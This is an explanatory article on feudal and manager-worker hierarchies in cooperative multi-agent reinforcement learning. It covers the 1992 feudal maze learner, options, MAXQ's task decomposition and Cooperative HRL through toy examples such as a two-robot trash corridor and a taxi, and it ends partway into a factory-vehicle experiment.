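# Feudal and manager-worker hierarchies in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

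## What problem do managers and workers solve in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning applies this method to a team whose members share a goal, such as a fleet of warehouse robots. Feudal and manager-worker hierarchies are one way of organising such a team. A manager is a learner that sets subgoals for other learners, less often than they act. A worker is a learner at the lowest level that acts in the environment while following a subgoal. The idea dates from 1992, when Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton tried it on a single agent in a maze.

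It is easiest to see what a manager is for by looking at what goes wrong without one. Picture a straight corridor with a depot in the middle and a rubbish bin at each end, bin A ten steps to the left and bin B ten steps to the right. Each bin holds one load. Two robots start at the depot, and each has four actions: step left, step right, pick up, put down. The job ends when both loads are at the depot. (This is a toy cousin of the trash-collection task on which Makar, Mahadevan and Ghavamzadeh tested a team hierarchy in 2001.)

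### One robot and one bin

We start with a single robot and bin A. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here means the positions of the robot and the load. At each step the robot chooses an *action*, the environment moves to a new state, and the robot receives a *reward*, which is 1 when the load reaches the depot and 0 otherwise. We call this the task reward because it comes from the environment and measures success at the overall task. The robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, which maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions.

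The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. The *value function* gives the expected discounted sum of future rewards from each state under a given policy. The states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor together make up a Markov decision process, the standard model of the field. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

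The shortest solution takes 22 decisions: ten steps left, one to pick up, ten steps right and one to put down. With γ at 0.9, the final reward is worth about 0.11 at the first step.

Q-learning is the best-known way to find such a solution. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step it corrects the estimate:

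Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α ( r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over every action a′ available in s′, and α is a small learning rate. The part in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a newer one. Policy gradient methods directly adjust the policy's parameters so that actions followed by high rewards become more probable. Actor-critic methods combine the two approaches. A critic learns a value function, and the actor, which is the policy, shifts towards actions that turned out better than the critic predicted. Most of the team methods that Amato (2024) surveys in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* extend one of these approaches.

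A flat learner has no hierarchy and chooses primitive actions directly. In this corridor it has two separate problems. The first is that the reward is rare. A robot that picks actions at random produces the exact 22-action sequence about once in 18 trillion attempts. Longer, wandering routes also succeed, so the real odds are far better, but until the first success every reward is zero and the robot has nothing to learn from.

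The reward also comes late. Suppose the table of estimates starts at zero. The first success changes only the entry for putting the load down at the depot. The second success, along the same route, changes the entry before it. The robot needs 22 successes to change its estimate for the first step. Practical algorithms carry rewards back over several steps at once, which helps a good deal, but the evidence still has to pass back through every decision, and longer tasks have more decisions.

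### Decisions that last

Temporal abstraction means treating a course of action that lasts many steps as one decision. A Markov decision process cannot represent this, because every action in it takes exactly one step. A semi-Markov decision process lets an action last a variable number of steps.

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) connects Markov decision processes and semi-Markov ones through what it calls *options*. An option has three parts: a policy to follow, a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state, and an initiation set of states in which the option may start. In the paper's example of opening a door, the policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it. The option terminates when the door is open, and it can start only in states where there is a door. A primitive action is an option that always lasts one step, so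 a learner can use the same methods to choose among primitive actions and longer options. Adding any fixed set of options to a Markov decision process yields a semi-Markov one. Options are one of several formalisms for temporal abstraction, and they are widely used.

Give the robot an option "clear bin A" that runs for all 22 steps. If an option o starts in state s, lasts k steps and ends in s′, the Q-learning update becomes

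Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α ( R + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) )

where R is the discounted reward the robot collected along the way and the maximum runs over the options available in s′. The first success now moves the estimate for the first decision, because there is only one decision. The true value is still 0.11, since the robot walks just as far. What has shrunk is the chain through which the evidence travels. In larger problems, according to Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, hundreds of primitive steps may reduce to a handful of option-level decisions. Exploration gets easier too: a robot that picks options at random commits to going somewhere, while one that picks single steps at random mostly jitters around the depot.

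All this assumes that someone has already written or trained the option. Klissarov and colleagues warn that discovering a good hierarchy can take more experience and computation than solving the problem without one. They also point out that primitive actions alone can always express the best policy, whereas a fixed set of options may not.

### Two robots

With the second robot in the corridor, what happens next depends on both robots' actions, and neither of them sees everything. The model for this is the partially observable Markov game. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits Michael Littman with introducing Markov games as the multi-agent generalisation of Markov decision processes. As Ahilan and Dayan (2019) set it out in *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, such a game for N agents has

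- a set of states;
- a set of actions and a set of observations for each agent;
- a transition function, which gives the probabilities of the next state from the current state and all N actions together;
- a reward function for each agent, which also depends on the state and on everyone's actions.

Each agent receives a private observation and tries to maximise its own discounted sum of rewards. In the fully cooperative case, which Amato calls a Dec-POMDP (decentralised partially observable Markov decision process), all agents have the same reward function. A single observation is incomplete, so an agent generally does better if it remembers its past observations and actions, but this makes the number of possible policies enormous. For four agents with four actions and five observations each, Amato counts more than 10^(23,000,000) joint policies over ten steps.

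In the corridor, each robot sees its own position and gripper, and it sees inside a bin only when standing next to it. Both robots receive a reward of 1 when the second load reaches the depot.

The simplest approach is independent learning, in which each robot runs its own copy of Q-learning on its own observations and treats the other robot as part of the environment. This sometimes works well, but it has three problems.

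Non-stationarity means that the environment seems to change to one learner because the other learners keep changing their behaviour. If, for simplicity, both robots could see the full state, the transition probabilities that robot 1 experiences would be

P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂)

with the sum running over robot 2's actions a₂. The true dynamics P are fixed, but robot 2's policy π₂ sits inside the formula, and robot 2 is learning. Robot 1 may find that walking to bin A pays, because robot 2 has been going to bin B. Then robot 2 tries bin A, and the same walk leads robot 1 to an empty bin. The usual proof that Q-learning converges needs fixed transition probabilities. What assumptions would let independent Q-learners converge, and to what, is still an open question in Amato's account.

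Credit assignment is the problem of working out which decision, or which agent, produced a reward. The lone robot had to identify only the decision, but the team must also identify the agent. Suppose robot 1 clears both bins while robot 2 paces beside the depot. Both receive the same reward of 1, so robot 2's update makes it more likely to pace again.

The last difficulty is coordinating on one of several good equilibria, which can remain a problem even after perfect learning. Here there are two equally good best plans: robot 1 goes to A and robot 2 to B, or the other way round. Each robot therefore estimates the same value for both bins. If each breaks the tie at random, they pick the same bin half the time. One of them then finds it empty, crosses the whole corridor and comes back, and the job takes 43 steps instead of 22. Amato makes the general point that when several joint policies are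 optimal, agents cannot tell from their individual Q-values which one the others are following.

One solution is to merge the two robots into a single learner that picks both actions. It would choose among 16 joint actions at each step, which is manageable, but with ten robots there would be more than a million. The robots would also have to report to the centre at every step. The more popular compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution, in which training uses information from all agents, but each agent then acts on its own observations. A common version gives the critic all the information and the actor only its local view. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the critic can use this information because it plays no part in execution. Amato knows of no formal definition of centralised training with decentralised execution, and applies the term to methods that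 use any information or coordination during learning that the agents will lack afterwards.

A critic that observes both robots can account for where robot 2 went when it evaluates robot 1's walk to bin A, but it doesn't address the 22 steps. Researchers disagree about how much accounting for the other robot helps in practice.

### Adding a manager

With a hierarchy, a manager at the depot can see both bins and both robots. At the start, it sends each robot a subgoal, "A" or "B". Two of the four possible assignments are good. The manager receives the task reward. Each robot is now a worker and receives an intrinsic reward, which is a reward for fulfilling its subgoal. This reward is 1 when the load from the robot's assigned bin reaches the depot, regardless of what happens to the other load.

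One learner now chooses between the two equally good plans for both robots. Robot 2 gets no reward for pacing. Non-stationarity also eases. Ahilan and Dayan argue that a worker rewarded for obeying becomes more predictable to its manager, although this holds only once the worker has learned to obey. Early in training, a manager will underrate subgoals that its workers cannot yet reach.

Strictly speaking, the problem is also no longer fully cooperative, because the manager and the workers have different reward functions, but it is still a Markov game.

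What the manager has not done is save the robots any walking, or any primitive decisions. They still make 22 each. The manager has one decision to learn instead of a long chain, but a worker with the subgoal "A" waits exactly as long for its reward as the lone flat learner did. To shorten that wait the manager has to divide the trip as well, by sending "fetch from A" at the start and "deliver to the depot" once the robot has the load. For the best possible run, the counts are:

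| | Flat learners | Manager assigns bins | Manager assigns bins and splits trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's decisions | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Robots' primitive decisions | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| Steps before a robot's first reward | 22 | 22 | 11 |
| Robots that must succeed for that reward | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The middle column shows a hierarchy over agents, with one manager and many workers. It divides the labour, and its benefits are better coordination and credit assignment. The drop from 22 steps to 11 comes from a hierarchy over time, in which a slow level chooses what to do next and a fast level does it. A single agent can have a hierarchy over time, as the lone robot did with its options.

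Shortening the sequence of decisions and dividing the labour are separate problems. If each robot has the options "clear bin A" and "clear bin B" and no manager, the team makes two high-level decisions instead of 44 primitive ones, yet the robots still pick the same bin half the time. Making fewer decisions is still useful. *Planning for Decentralized Control of Multiple Robots Under Uncertainty (2014)* argues for such long actions because robots then need to coordinate only when they choose one, not at every time step. Conversely, a supervisor that reissued the assignments at each of the 22 steps would divide the labour without shortening the sequence of decisions.

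Either kind can also do harm if it fits the task badly. Suppose bin A holds three loads and bin B holds one, and the manager can only assign each robot one bin for the whole task. Robot 1, assigned to bin A, makes three trips and finishes after 66 steps, while robot 2 stands idle from step 22. Two flat learners would make two trips each and finish in 44 steps if they found the best plan.

In most work on feudal reinforcement learning before 2019, including the 1992 maze learner, each manager had only one active worker at any moment, so the hierarchy divided tasks over time. Ahilan and Dayan set out to divide tasks across simultaneous workers as well.

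## How did the first feudal learner work?

The 1992 maze learner used many managers to guide one agent to a goal square in an unknown place. In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton modelled it on a fiefdom. Each manager sets tasks for the managers below it and decides how to reward or punish them, and a manager above treats it the same way. Only the learners at the bottom move the agent. Dayan and Hinton call these managers too, but they are workers in the sense used so far. The paper credits the idea of one Q-learner setting tasks for another to earlier work by Hinton and to Christopher Watkins's 1989 thesis.

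### A maze cut into quarters

Dayan and Hinton illustrate their method with a maze of 8 by 8 squares that contains a U-shaped barrier. They divide the maze into four quarters, each quarter into four blocks, and each block into four squares. One manager is responsible for the whole maze, four for the quarters, and sixteen for the blocks.

A manager has five commands. North, South, East and West each mean "take the agent to the next region of the same size in that direction". The fifth, written \*, means "search for the goal inside the region where the agent is now". A hierarchy needs this command, though a flat learner doesn't, because at some point the agent has to stop travelling between large regions and look inside one. At the top level, the only possible command is to search, because the whole maze has no neighbours, and at the bottom level only the four moves remain, because a single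 square has nothing inside it to search.

Every manager keeps its own table of Q-values, Q(s, c, a), where s is the part of its region that contains the agent, c is the command it has received from above, and a is the command it might send down. Compared with a flat learner's Q(s, a), this adds the command from above to the state, so the manager can learn a different best action for the same position under each command.

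Commands also acquire their meaning this way. At the start, "South" is an arbitrary label to the manager that receives it. By trying different choices, that manager learns which transitions earn a reward under this label. Once it has learned, the meaning of "South" is the effect that the label has on its choices.

Dayan and Hinton give an example that starts in column 6, row 6, with rows numbered from the south. Ignoring the barrier, one command could travel down like this:

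1. The top manager registers only which quarter the agent is in. It picks South, which asks for the agent to end up in the quarter below.
2. The manager of the agent's quarter now has the command South and an agent in the block that spans columns 5 to 6 and rows 5 to 6. Its Q-values estimate the length of the path to either of the two blocks just across the border. It also picks South.
3. The manager of that block has the command South and an agent in column 6, row 6. It picks South, and the agent moves one square, to row 5.

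The agent is still in the same block and the same quarter, so the block's manager keeps control and chooses again. A second move south takes the agent to row 4, across the borders of both the block and the quarter, and completes the order at all three levels. At each level, the learner chooses partly at random, using the standard softmax method, which gives actions that look better a higher probability but never rules out the others.

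Only one sub-manager at each level of this system is active at any time, so a manager cannot choose which one to command. Earlier in 1992, Satinder Singh had studied the reverse arrangement, in which a manager learned to pick, from several sub-managers, the one whose Q-values were most accurate in the current state, but did not set it tasks.

### Learning only from obedience

The Q-values in the maze estimate path lengths, so smaller is better. Dayan and Hinton describe their update in words. In the notation of ordinary Q-learning it comes to roughly this:

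Q(s, c, a) ← Q(s, c, a) + α ( ℓ + min Q(s′, c, a′) − Q(s, c, a) )

Here ℓ is the length of the path from s to s′, and the minimum is over the commands a′ available in s′. If s′ already fulfils the command c, zero replaces the minimum. The update happens only at levels where the agent has changed region and only if the transition was the one ordered at every lower level.

The agent in row 5 also illustrates the second condition. If the quarter's manager orders South but the block's manager moves the agent sideways into a neighbouring block, the quarter's manager records nothing. Recording the outcome under "South" would teach it that South is a bad order, when the actual problem is that its subordinate cannot yet carry the order out. In the paper's phrase, managers should learn only from "the fruits of the honest labour" of those below them.

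This deals with part of the non-stationarity problem, because workers' early mistakes no longer distort their manager's estimates. However, the system discards a lot of experience. It also needs a time-out, because a manager may receive an order it cannot fulfil, such as searching for the goal in the wrong region.

The condition also determines the order in which the levels learn. At first only the bottom levels improve, because the levels above them cannot update until the bottom levels carry out their commands. Later the top levels learn where the agent should go, and they learn it quickly because the top manager has only four locations to distinguish.

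### Reward hiding and information hiding

One of the design's two main principles is reward hiding, which means that a manager rewards its sub-manager for obeying, whether or not obeying helps with the manager's own task. Suppose the goal is in the north-west quarter, the agent is in the north-east quarter, and the top manager mistakenly orders South. The north-east quarter's manager still earns its reward by getting the agent to the south-east quarter, although this takes the agent further from the goal.

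The opposite case, in which a manager disobeys but the search succeeds, looks harsher. The agent is in the right quarter, and that quarter's manager has been told to search. It orders the block's manager to go South, but the block's manager mistakenly goes east and the agent lands on the goal. The block's manager gets no reward because it did not follow the order. Under the obedience condition, the quarter's manager does not learn from this success either.

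The principle provides rewards early in learning. The flat robot in the corridor had nothing to learn from until its first complete success, but in the maze, the low-level managers can become competent at moving between regions before the agent has ever reached the goal. Several later designs loosen the principle and reward workers partly for the overall task. This alternative existed from the beginning. J. W. Jameson, working independently of Dayan and Hinton, built two versions of a two-level learner that balanced an upended pole. In one, the low-level agent's reinforcement depended on its squared error in following a trajectory set by the high-level agent. In the other, both agents received the same reinforcement from the world, and the low-level agent also had to make its predictions of future reinforcement depend on the high-level agent's output. Both versions kept the pole up for long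 periods.

Information hiding means that each level sees only the detail it needs for its own decisions. A sub-manager does not know what task its manager has received, and a manager does not know how the levels below carried out its orders. But a manager does need to know when a task counts as done and roughly what it cost.

The saving can be calculated for the maze of 32 by 32 squares that Dayan and Hinton used in their experiment. If the quartering continues down to single squares, the managers that choose the moves need one value for each combination of square, command and move, or 1,024 × 5 × 4 = 20,480 values. If they also had to consider the commands at the three levels above, with five possibilities each, they would need 125 times as many, about 2.6 million.

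### Slower at first, faster later

Dayan and Hinton compared the feudal learner with standard one-step Q-learning on two tasks in the larger maze. The learners first had to find the goal, then find it again after the researchers moved it. Dayan and Hinton measured the average number of steps to the goal over all possible starting squares and plotted it over 500 learning iterations.

On the first task, the feudal learner initially improved more slowly than the flat learner. It wasted many moves that did not carry out any order, and it had to learn not to attempt impossible moves or search in the wrong places. It then overtook the flat learner and improved much faster. Dayan and Hinton attributed this to exploration. Once the top level favours some part of the maze, one command sends the agent there without it having to explore every square on the way. Trials on mazes of other sizes suggested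 that the harder the maze, the sooner the feudal learner overtakes the flat one.

The second task followed a similar pattern. The feudal learner was slow to stop searching in the old place, but then it explored efficiently because its lower levels could still move from region to region. It could go from one quarter to another even where doing so had never helped it reach the first goal. The flat learner's Q-values, by contrast, covered only the route to one target.

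The result is only suggestive. Dayan and Hinton warn that they made little effort to optimise the learning parameters and that readers should interpret the curves with care. The baseline was also weak, because one-step Q-learning is slow to carry rewards back. The experiment supports better exploration as the explanation fairly well, since the advantage appeared where better exploration should help: late in training, in bigger mazes and after a change of goal.

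### What the authors conceded

The feudal learner does not always find the shortest route. In the 8 by 8 maze, the trained system goes north from one square on the edge although south would be better, which Dayan and Hinton attribute to the way they divided the space. This can happen because any crossing of the border fulfils the command South, so the lower-level manager will take the crossing nearest to the agent, even if another would leave the agent closer to the goal. Information hiding prevents the manager from learning which crossing is better for reaching the goal.

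The learner also spends effort on useless subtasks, because every sub-manager has to learn to satisfy every command it might receive, including those no sensible manager would send. Across all levels, the tables for the 32 by 32 maze hold 28,900 values, about seven times the 4,096 of a flat learner. Dayan and Hinton conclude that the design suits environments where the tasks change, since skills that are useless today may become useful later.

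Dayan and Hinton considered a third problem more serious, which is that a coarse state can leave out details on which the future depends. For example, a wall might divide the north-east quarter into a left and a right half, with a way south only from the left. The top manager knows only that the agent is in the north-east quarter, but the agent can easily follow the order to go South from the left half and cannot follow it from the right. The manager's decision problem is therefore no longer Markov. They accept that this can make a task insoluble, and suggested borrowing a method from Andrew Moore and Christopher Atkeson that detects such cases and switches to a finer division.

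The method depends on someone first finding a sensible way to divide the task. Quartering works in a maze because each large region is one connected area. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore note in their 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, that the designer must also fix the commands and their rewards before learning starts. Dayan and Hinton sketched a way around this, in which a manager would observe which states tend to follow one another and use those states as goals. In FeUdal Networks, a 2017 deep-learning system, the manager learned the subgoals.

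### Does the learning settle down?

The 1992 paper contains no proof that the levels will converge, and non-stationarity is a reason to doubt that they will. In *Theoretical Remarks on Feudal Hierarchies and Reinforcement Learning*, Carvalho, Melo and Santos (2023) showed that non-stationarity does not necessarily prevent convergence.

They treat a hierarchy with one manager and one worker as two linked Markov decision processes. The worker's state combines the environment's state with the current subgoal. The manager's actions are subgoals, and the outcome of each depends on the worker's policy. Their main assumption is that the current subtask ends with probability 1 − γ at every step, whatever the worker has achieved. If γ is 0.9, a subtask lasts nine steps on average.

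Let P be the matrix of one-step transition probabilities when the worker follows its policy for a given subgoal. Over t steps the transition matrix is P multiplied by itself t times. Averaging over the random length of the subtask gives the transition probabilities that the manager faces:

P(manager) = (1 − γ) (I − γP)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists, and it varies continuously with P. A small change in the worker's policy therefore makes only a small change in the manager's problem, and if the worker's policy converges, the manager's transition probabilities, rewards and values converge as well. Carvalho and colleagues then prove that a manager using Q-learning reaches the correct values with probability 1. For this they need finite sets of states, actions and subgoals, a manager that tries every subgoal in every state infinitely often, and learning rates that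 shrink at the usual pace. The argument extends to any number of levels.

"Correct" here means that the manager learns the best use of this particular worker and this set of subgoals, which may still be worse than the best flat policy. The system in the theorem also differs slightly from the 1992 one. Its manager learns from every outcome, whether or not the worker obeyed. More importantly, it sees the full state of the environment, so the proof does not cover the problem of coarse states, which worried Dayan and Hinton most. A follow-up by Carvalho, Santos and Melo (2025), *Reinforcement Learning in Convergently Non-Stationary Environments*, extends the convergence result to deep Q-learning methods, provided that the features they learn also converge.

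In these proofs the worker's learning does not depend on the manager. Manenti and Iannelli (2025), in *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, let each level depend on the other, with a new subgoal every T steps. They require the worker to learn on a faster timescale, with the ratio of the manager's learning rate to the worker's shrinking towards zero. The manager then hardly changes while the worker learns, and the worker is always close to its best as the manager learns. Both tables of Q-values converge, provided, among other conditions, that the policies change smoothly with the Q-values. Their manager, too, sees the full state.

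In a small grid world, a manager that learned faster sped up early learning, but one that learned too fast had trouble reaching the best policy. Manenti and Iannelli also repeated the old test of moving the goal. A learner trained on the first goal needed about 6,816 episodes to master the second, against 8,620 for one that started from scratch. This 21 per cent reduction doesn't count the 5,000 episodes of training on the first goal, so it is a gain only if that training was needed anyway.

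Convergence doesn't guarantee fast learning, which was the original selling point. *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions on the low-level dynamics under which an algorithm can learn both levels in parallel from a number of samples that grows only polynomially with problem size. For tasks with a goal and rare rewards, its upper bound on the samples needed is strictly lower than the bound for the equivalent flat algorithm. This result is the closest so far to a proof of the speed advantage suggested by the 1992 curves, but comparing two upper bounds cannot show that the flat algorithm needs more samples.

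## How did MAXQ let a team coordinate on subtasks?

The 1992 maze learner divided space, so its managers could give only orders such as "go South". *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) divided the task instead. With MAXQ, a designer breaks a job into named subtasks, and a single agent learns how to do each one and what order to do them in. A year later, three researchers gave every agent in a team a copy of the same breakdown, so that they could coordinate on whole subtasks and ignore each other's individual moves.

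### A taxi and its task graph

Dietterich's main example is a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid with four squares marked red, green, blue and yellow. A passenger waits at one marked square and wants to go to another. The taxi has six primitive actions: four moves, pick up and put down. The reward is −1 for every action, +20 for a delivery, and −10 for an illegal attempt to pick up or put down.

The designer draws a *task graph*, which lists the subtasks and what each may use:

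- Root is the whole job and uses Get and Put.
- Get fetches the passenger, using Navigate and the pick-up action.
- Put delivers the passenger, using Navigate and the put-down action.
- Navigate drives to a given marked square, using the four moves.

For each subtask, the designer also specifies the states in which it ends and, optionally, an intrinsic reward, which Dietterich calls a pseudo-reward, for ending in one state rather than another. The graph then runs like a program with subroutines. Root starts Get, Get starts Navigate with red as its target, and Navigate chooses a move. When the taxi reaches the red square, Navigate ends and Get chooses again. One agent makes all these choices, so this is a hierarchy over time.

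MAXQ learns the value of a choice in two parts. V(a, s) is the expected reward that the agent collects while it carries out subtask a from state s. The *completion function* C(i, s, a) is the expected reward for finishing the parent task i after a has ended, discounted back to the moment when a began. Choosing a as part of i is therefore worth

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

If a is a primitive action, V(a, s) is its expected immediate reward. If a is a subtask, V(a, s) is the Q-value of the best choice within a, and the same formula applies one level down.

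Suppose the taxi is one square south of red, where the passenger is waiting to go to blue, seven moves from red. Without discounting, the values add up from the bottom of the graph like this:

| Choice | V (doing it) | C (finishing the parent) | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, within Navigate | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Navigate to red, within Get | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Get, within Root | −2 | 12 | 10 |

The Q in each row becomes the V in the row below. The 12 in the last row is the 20 for the delivery minus 1 for each of the seven moves and the put-down. A direct count gives the same total of 10, since the ten actions subtract 10 and the delivery adds 20. The agent stores only the completion values and the values of the primitive actions, and computes the rest as needed.

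### Where the saving comes from

Splitting the values up reduces their number only when duplicates are merged. A flat Q-learner needs 3,000 values for the taxi problem, while MAXQ in its plain form needs 14,000, a large share of them duplicates. The best route to the red square is the same whether or not the taxi has a passenger, so Navigate needs only 400 completion values instead of 8,000. Get always ends at the passenger's square, wherever the taxi started, so the value of finishing Root after Get depends only on the passenger's origin and destination, which takes 16 values instead of 500. (This second reduction is lost if the agent discounts rewards, because the value then also depends on how long Get took.) With all such reductions, the total falls to 632.

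MAXQ also uses information hiding, but it guards against the coarse states that worried Dayan and Hinton. Dietterich gives five conditions under which a subtask can safely ignore part of the state, and proves that learning still converges when they hold.

Dietterich tested the method on a harder version of the taxi problem, in which moves sometimes slipped sideways and the passenger sometimes changed destination just after setting off. Without the savings, MAXQ converged more slowly than flat Q-learning. With them, it reached the best performance its hierarchy allowed after about 40,000 steps, roughly half as many as the flat learner needed to reach that level. The flat learner then surpassed it, because a MAXQ taxi that has started Navigate drives all the way to the old destination before it can respond to the change. Dietterich closed this gap by gradually letting the agent interrupt its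 subtasks, until it chose again at every level after every step.

In Ron Parr's large maze of hallways and obstacles, MAXQ learned about ten times faster than flat Q-learning even though it stored more values (52,043 against fewer than 16,704), so a smaller table cannot fully explain its speed. The designer's graph restricted the agent to sensible behaviour such as going down a hallway or following a wall. Most of the advantage probably came from this prior knowledge, which the flat learner lacked.

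### Two meanings of "best"

A task graph rules out some policies, so "the best policy" becomes ambiguous. A policy is *hierarchically optimal* if it has the highest expected reward among policies that fit the graph. It is *recursively optimal* if each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it. Neither necessarily matches the best unrestricted policy, as in the example of the passenger who changed destination.

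Dietterich illustrates the difference with two rooms joined by an upper and a lower door. A robot starts in the left room and must reach a goal in the right one, and every move gives a reward of -1. The designer defines one subtask, Exit, that ends when the robot goes through either door, and another for walking on to the goal. The goal is two moves from the square just beyond the upper door and six from the square just beyond the lower one.

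Both doors are equally good for the Exit subtask, so its best policy is to use the nearer one. From some squares near the lower door, this makes the whole trip longer. Each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, so the overall policy is recursively optimal, but a policy that always used the upper door would fit the same graph and collect more reward. The feudal learner had the same weakness when it crossed the nearest border.

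The designer could fix this with an intrinsic reward of −2 for leaving by the upper door and −6 for leaving by the lower, but these values come from the solution, which the designer does not have yet. In 1995, Thomas Dean and Shieh-Hong Lin proposed guessing the values, solving the problem, correcting the guesses and solving it again. This method reaches a hierarchically optimal policy, but it is not always faster than solving the flat problem.

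Dietterich settles for recursive optimality because it makes subtasks reusable. To choose the right door, Exit would need the goal's location and a different policy for different goals. A robot that always leaves by the nearest door needs only one policy, which works for any goal, though not equally well. However, Dietterich warns that recursively optimal policies may be much worse than hierarchically optimal ones.

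Dietterich proves that the MAXQ algorithm converges with probability 1 to a recursively optimal policy. The proof works upwards from the primitive actions, showing that each subtask's policy converges once the policies below it have converged. It requires the usual conditions on exploration and learning rates, plus a fixed rule for breaking ties. Without that rule, an agent could keep switching between equally good policies for a subtask, which would keep changing the parent's problem because those policies may leave the agent in different states.

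### How MAXQ differs from feudal learning

In both systems a person decides what the subtasks can be, but MAXQ takes more work than dividing a maze into quarters, because the designer must specify when each subtask ends and which actions it allows. These choices are easy to get wrong. In the two-room example, if the second subtask ended when the robot either reached the goal or left the right-hand room, a robot that could also move west might go back and forth through the doors forever.

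The larger difference is that MAXQ counts the task reward at every level, whereas the feudal learner relies on reward hiding. Navigate receives a reward of −1 for each move because the taxi does, and the parent's reward for choosing a subtask is the value of that subtask, V(a, s). If the designer adds an intrinsic reward, the agent keeps it in a second completion function that it uses only for choices inside that subtask, so the values further up the graph contain only task reward.

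A MAXQ parent can therefore account for the penalties its subtasks will incur. Dietterich reports that this is why MAXQ outperformed feudal Q-learning on Dayan and Hinton's task, though he gives no figures.

Giving every level the task reward also has a drawback. Suppose the taxi can run out of fuel, with a penalty of 20. Navigate should not need the fuel level as an input, but without it, Navigate cannot predict the penalty. Dietterich's solution is for the designer to assign credit between the levels of the single agent by dividing the task reward by hand. The penalty for each move counts in Navigate, and the penalty for running out of fuel counts only in Root, where the agent decides whether to refuel.

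### A team with no manager

*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Makar, Mahadevan and Ghavamzadeh, 2001) extended MAXQ to teams. The method was later named Cooperative HRL (hierarchical reinforcement learning), and a journal version followed in 2006. The fullest description here comes from a technical report, *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan, 2004).

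Every agent has a copy of the same task graph and learns its own values. The designer marks a subtask as *cooperative* if coordination there makes a significant difference to the whole task. Usually only Root is cooperative. An agent takes account of what its teammates are doing only when it makes a choice within a cooperative subtask.

For this the agent needs a *joint completion function*. With two agents, the first agent's version is C₁(i, s, a₂, a₁), the expected discounted reward for completing the cooperative subtask i after agent 1 has done a₁, given that agent 2 is doing a₂. The value of a choice becomes

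Q₁(i, s, a₂, a₁) = V₁(a₁, s) + C₁(i, s, a₂, a₁)

and each further teammate adds one more entry to the brackets. The entries are subtasks such as "collect the trash from can 2", never primitive actions such as "follow the wall".

In the corridor with two bins, suppose the goal is to finish in the fewest steps and robot 2 has announced that it is clearing bin B. If robot 1 clears A, the job takes 22 steps, but if it also heads for B, the job takes 43. A joint table can store both numbers. A robot that ignored its teammate would have to average them, and if robot 2 chose each bin half the time, both bins would appear to take 32.5 steps. With joint values, the robot that chooses second takes the other bin.

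The team has no manager. Each agent picks its own subtask at the top of its own copy of the graph and coordinates by responding to the choices its teammates have announced. No agent needs to see the whole corridor, but each must broadcast its choices, and its joint table grows with each additional teammate. The broadcasts are fairly infrequent because subtasks last a long time.

The method makes two approximations to stay manageable. The state s includes only what the agent itself can observe, on the assumption that a teammate's subtask indicates its location well enough. The first term, V₁, leaves out teammates entirely. Ghavamzadeh, Mahadevan and Makar (2003), in *Extending Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning to Continuous-Time, Average-Reward, and Multi-Agent Models*, describe this as a heuristic that treats the value of going to one trash can as independent of what the other robot is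 doing. This is reasonable unless the corridor is so narrow that the robots block each other.

Dietterich's convergence proof also does not carry over to a team, because of non-stationarity. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues state that they do not address this problem, and the 2004 report leaves open which team problems the method can solve nearly optimally.

### When one agent finishes first

Subtasks take different lengths of time, so a team needs a rule for when its members choose again. Say that robot 1 has finished its errand and robot 2 is halfway through a longer one. Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan describe three possibilities:

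- **Any:** as soon as one agent finishes, all the others break off and the whole team chooses again. Robot 2 may have to abandon a half-finished trip.
- **All:** agents that finish early wait for the rest, and then the whole team chooses together. Robot 1 stands idle.
- **Continue:** only the agent that has finished chooses again, and the others carry on. Robot 1 picks its next errand in light of what robot 2 is doing.

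The first two rules need a central mechanism to synchronise the team. Cooperative HRL uses "continue", which lets the agents decide separately, but robot 1 then has to work around robot 2's current subtask, even when swapping subtasks would be better for both.

### Trash cans and factory vehicles

The first test was a simulated office with three rooms, a corridor, two trash cans and a dump. A single robot could be in any of 124 situations, counting the direction it faced, and each of the two pieces of trash could be in one of three places, which gives 124 × 3 × 3 = 1,116 states. With two robots, the flat state space, meaning one not divided into subtasks, has 124 × 124 × 4 × 4 states, or about 246,000.

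The robots learned to take one can each, and they finished in far fewer steps than a single robot. This shows that the method can divide the labour, but the comparison is a weak test because two robots have an advantage over one whatever algorithm they use. Later work on deep hierarchies used the trash collection task again, with stronger comparisons.

The second test was much larger. Four automated vehicles served a simulated factory in which one-way tracks connected a warehouse with four workstations. The vehicles carried parts to the workstations and brought finished assemblies back. The measure of success was throughput, the number of assemblies delivered per unit of time. Each vehicle had eight top-level subtasks, one delivery and one collection for each workstation.

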